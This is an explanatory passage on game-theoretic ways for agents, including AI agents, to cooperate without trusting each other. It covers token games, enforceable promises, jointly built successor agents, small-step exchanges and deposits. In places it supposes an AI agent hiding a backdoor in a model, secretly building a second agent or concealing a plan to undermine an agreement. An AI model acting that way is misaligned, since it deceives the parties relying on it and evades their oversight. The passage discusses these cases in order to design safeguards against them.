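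Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is a *token game*. Each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their papers at the same time. Writing a word has no effect by itself, but the players have already promised what they will do for each combination of words.

| What they write | What they promise to do | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | Draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that both dare and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
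| A "dare", B "swerve" | A dares, B concedes and A pays B 3 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A "swerve", B "dare" | B concedes and A pays B 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | B concedes and A pays B 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice as before. If they therefore write down what they would have done anyway, neither gets less than before and at least one gets more. They don't have to agree on who would have won, but they must keep some risk of a crash, because they would have a reason to dare more often if daring became safe.

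This method works only if the game's outcomes leave room for improvement. Without the option to concede, every outcome except the crash would give the players a total of 6, the most they could get. A token game would have to leave those payoffs unchanged, and with them fixed, it couldn't improve the crash without changing the strategic choice.

A more general weakness is that someone still has to punish a broken promise. If A promises to give up defecting and then defects, B can prove the breach but still gets a payoff of −1. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that courts or the loss of reputation could enforce such promises. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that legal contracts are often incomplete and hard to enforce, and that reputation works only when others monitor behaviour accurately and the players are patient. In a single game between strangers, a deposit larger than 1 may be more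 reliable.

These promises also can't cover conduct that leaves no visible trace, such as secretly copying B's data. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) consider another kind of promise, in which players base their actions on how they would otherwise have played. This requires them to credibly reveal what they would have done. An AI agent might do so by disclosing its code, but the other side would then be back to having to verify that code.

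### Building an agent together

Two agents could also build a third to act for both of them. A participant in an online discussion about how AIs could verify each other's code suggested this, crediting the general idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The new agent, or *joint successor*, would pursue a negotiated mixture of the two agents' goals. They would build it where both could watch and neither had more control than the other. When B inspects A's existing system, by contrast, A controls what B sees.

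Building a model together has another advantage over inspecting a finished one, because the two builders could jointly generate the random numbers used in training. This would prevent one of Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors. The builders would still have to trust the hardware and predict what the model will do.

Another participant objected that each agent could still act outside the arrangement. A could help build the successor and then secretly build a second agent, or keep pursuing its own goals. He thought this left B with much the same problem, since instead of trusting A to cooperate, B has to trust A not to undermine the successor.

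The first participant replied that the original agents wouldn't have to shut down, because the successor would be better at cooperating with both of them and would outcompete them. He compared the successor to the United Nations, which countries set up for shared purposes while keeping their own governments. The other participant answered that the UN can't enforce its decisions. The first then suggested that the payoffs include a probability that the others discover a hidden plan before it takes effect. With the payoffs used here, and if an agent caught cheating gets 0, A does better by staying honest when this probability is at least one third.

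The reply is most convincing when the agents hand over whatever they could use to defect. In the disk-space version of the dilemma, both owners could give the successor permanent control of the disks. The successor could then open both, and A could not keep its disk closed. But A could break a promise not to attack B by using a machine it never handed over. To rule that out, B would need to know about all of A's resources, as it would to rule out a hidden process.

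### Taking small steps

B can also limit how much it risks at once. Suppose the two agents divide their exchange into *n* equal steps, each a Prisoner's Dilemma with all the payoffs divided by *n*. B sees the result of each step and stops after the first betrayal, so the most it can lose is 1/*n* instead of 1. With ten steps, a betrayal at the start leaves B with −0.1. If the first betrayal comes at the last step, B's gains from the first nine steps leave it with 9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.7.

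Betraying B early also leaves A worse off. In a ten-step exchange, A gains 0.1 by defecting at any step but loses 0.2 for each later step. Defecting at the first step therefore gains A 0.1 but loses it 1.8, as long as B would have kept cooperating.

The steps need to be equal, or at least none should be too large. If the last step is worth half the whole exchange, A can behave well until then and defect at that step, and B loses 0.5. Some things, such as a password, are also hard to split into useful parts.

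Checking each step takes effort too. Suppose one agent in ten will defect at the first opportunity and each check lowers B's payoff by 0.001. With *n* steps, B loses about 0.1/*n* on average to betrayal and 0.001*n* to checking. The total loss is lowest at ten steps, at about 0.02, compared with about 0.1 for either one step or a hundred.

A and B both gain by defecting at the last step, because nothing follows it. If both know this, they should also defect at the second-to-last step, since cooperating there won't earn them any cooperation at the last one. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so both players end up with 0. Game theorists call this *unravelling*. Dividing the exchange still limits B's loss to 1/*n*, but it doesn't give two self-interested agents a reason to start cooperating.

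One way to avoid unravelling is to keep both players from knowing which step will be the last. *CoopEval* describes this uncertainty as crucial for rational cooperation in repeated games. Suppose that after each step there is a probability δ of another, and that neither player cooperates again after a defection. A player who cooperates throughout then has an expected total payoff of 2/(1 − δ), while one who defects at once gets 3. Cooperation is at least as good if δ is at least one third. This method works for an open-ended trading relationship, but not for the delivery of a file whose size both sides know.

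A small deposit can prevent defection when the owners know which step is the last. If an exchange has *n* steps and each owner deposits slightly more than 1/*n*, which is lost at the first breach, neither gains by defecting at the last step, so cooperation doesn't unravel from the end. An exchange in a hundred steps needs deposits of just over 0.01 instead of 1, provided that the escrow holder can tell who broke the agreement.
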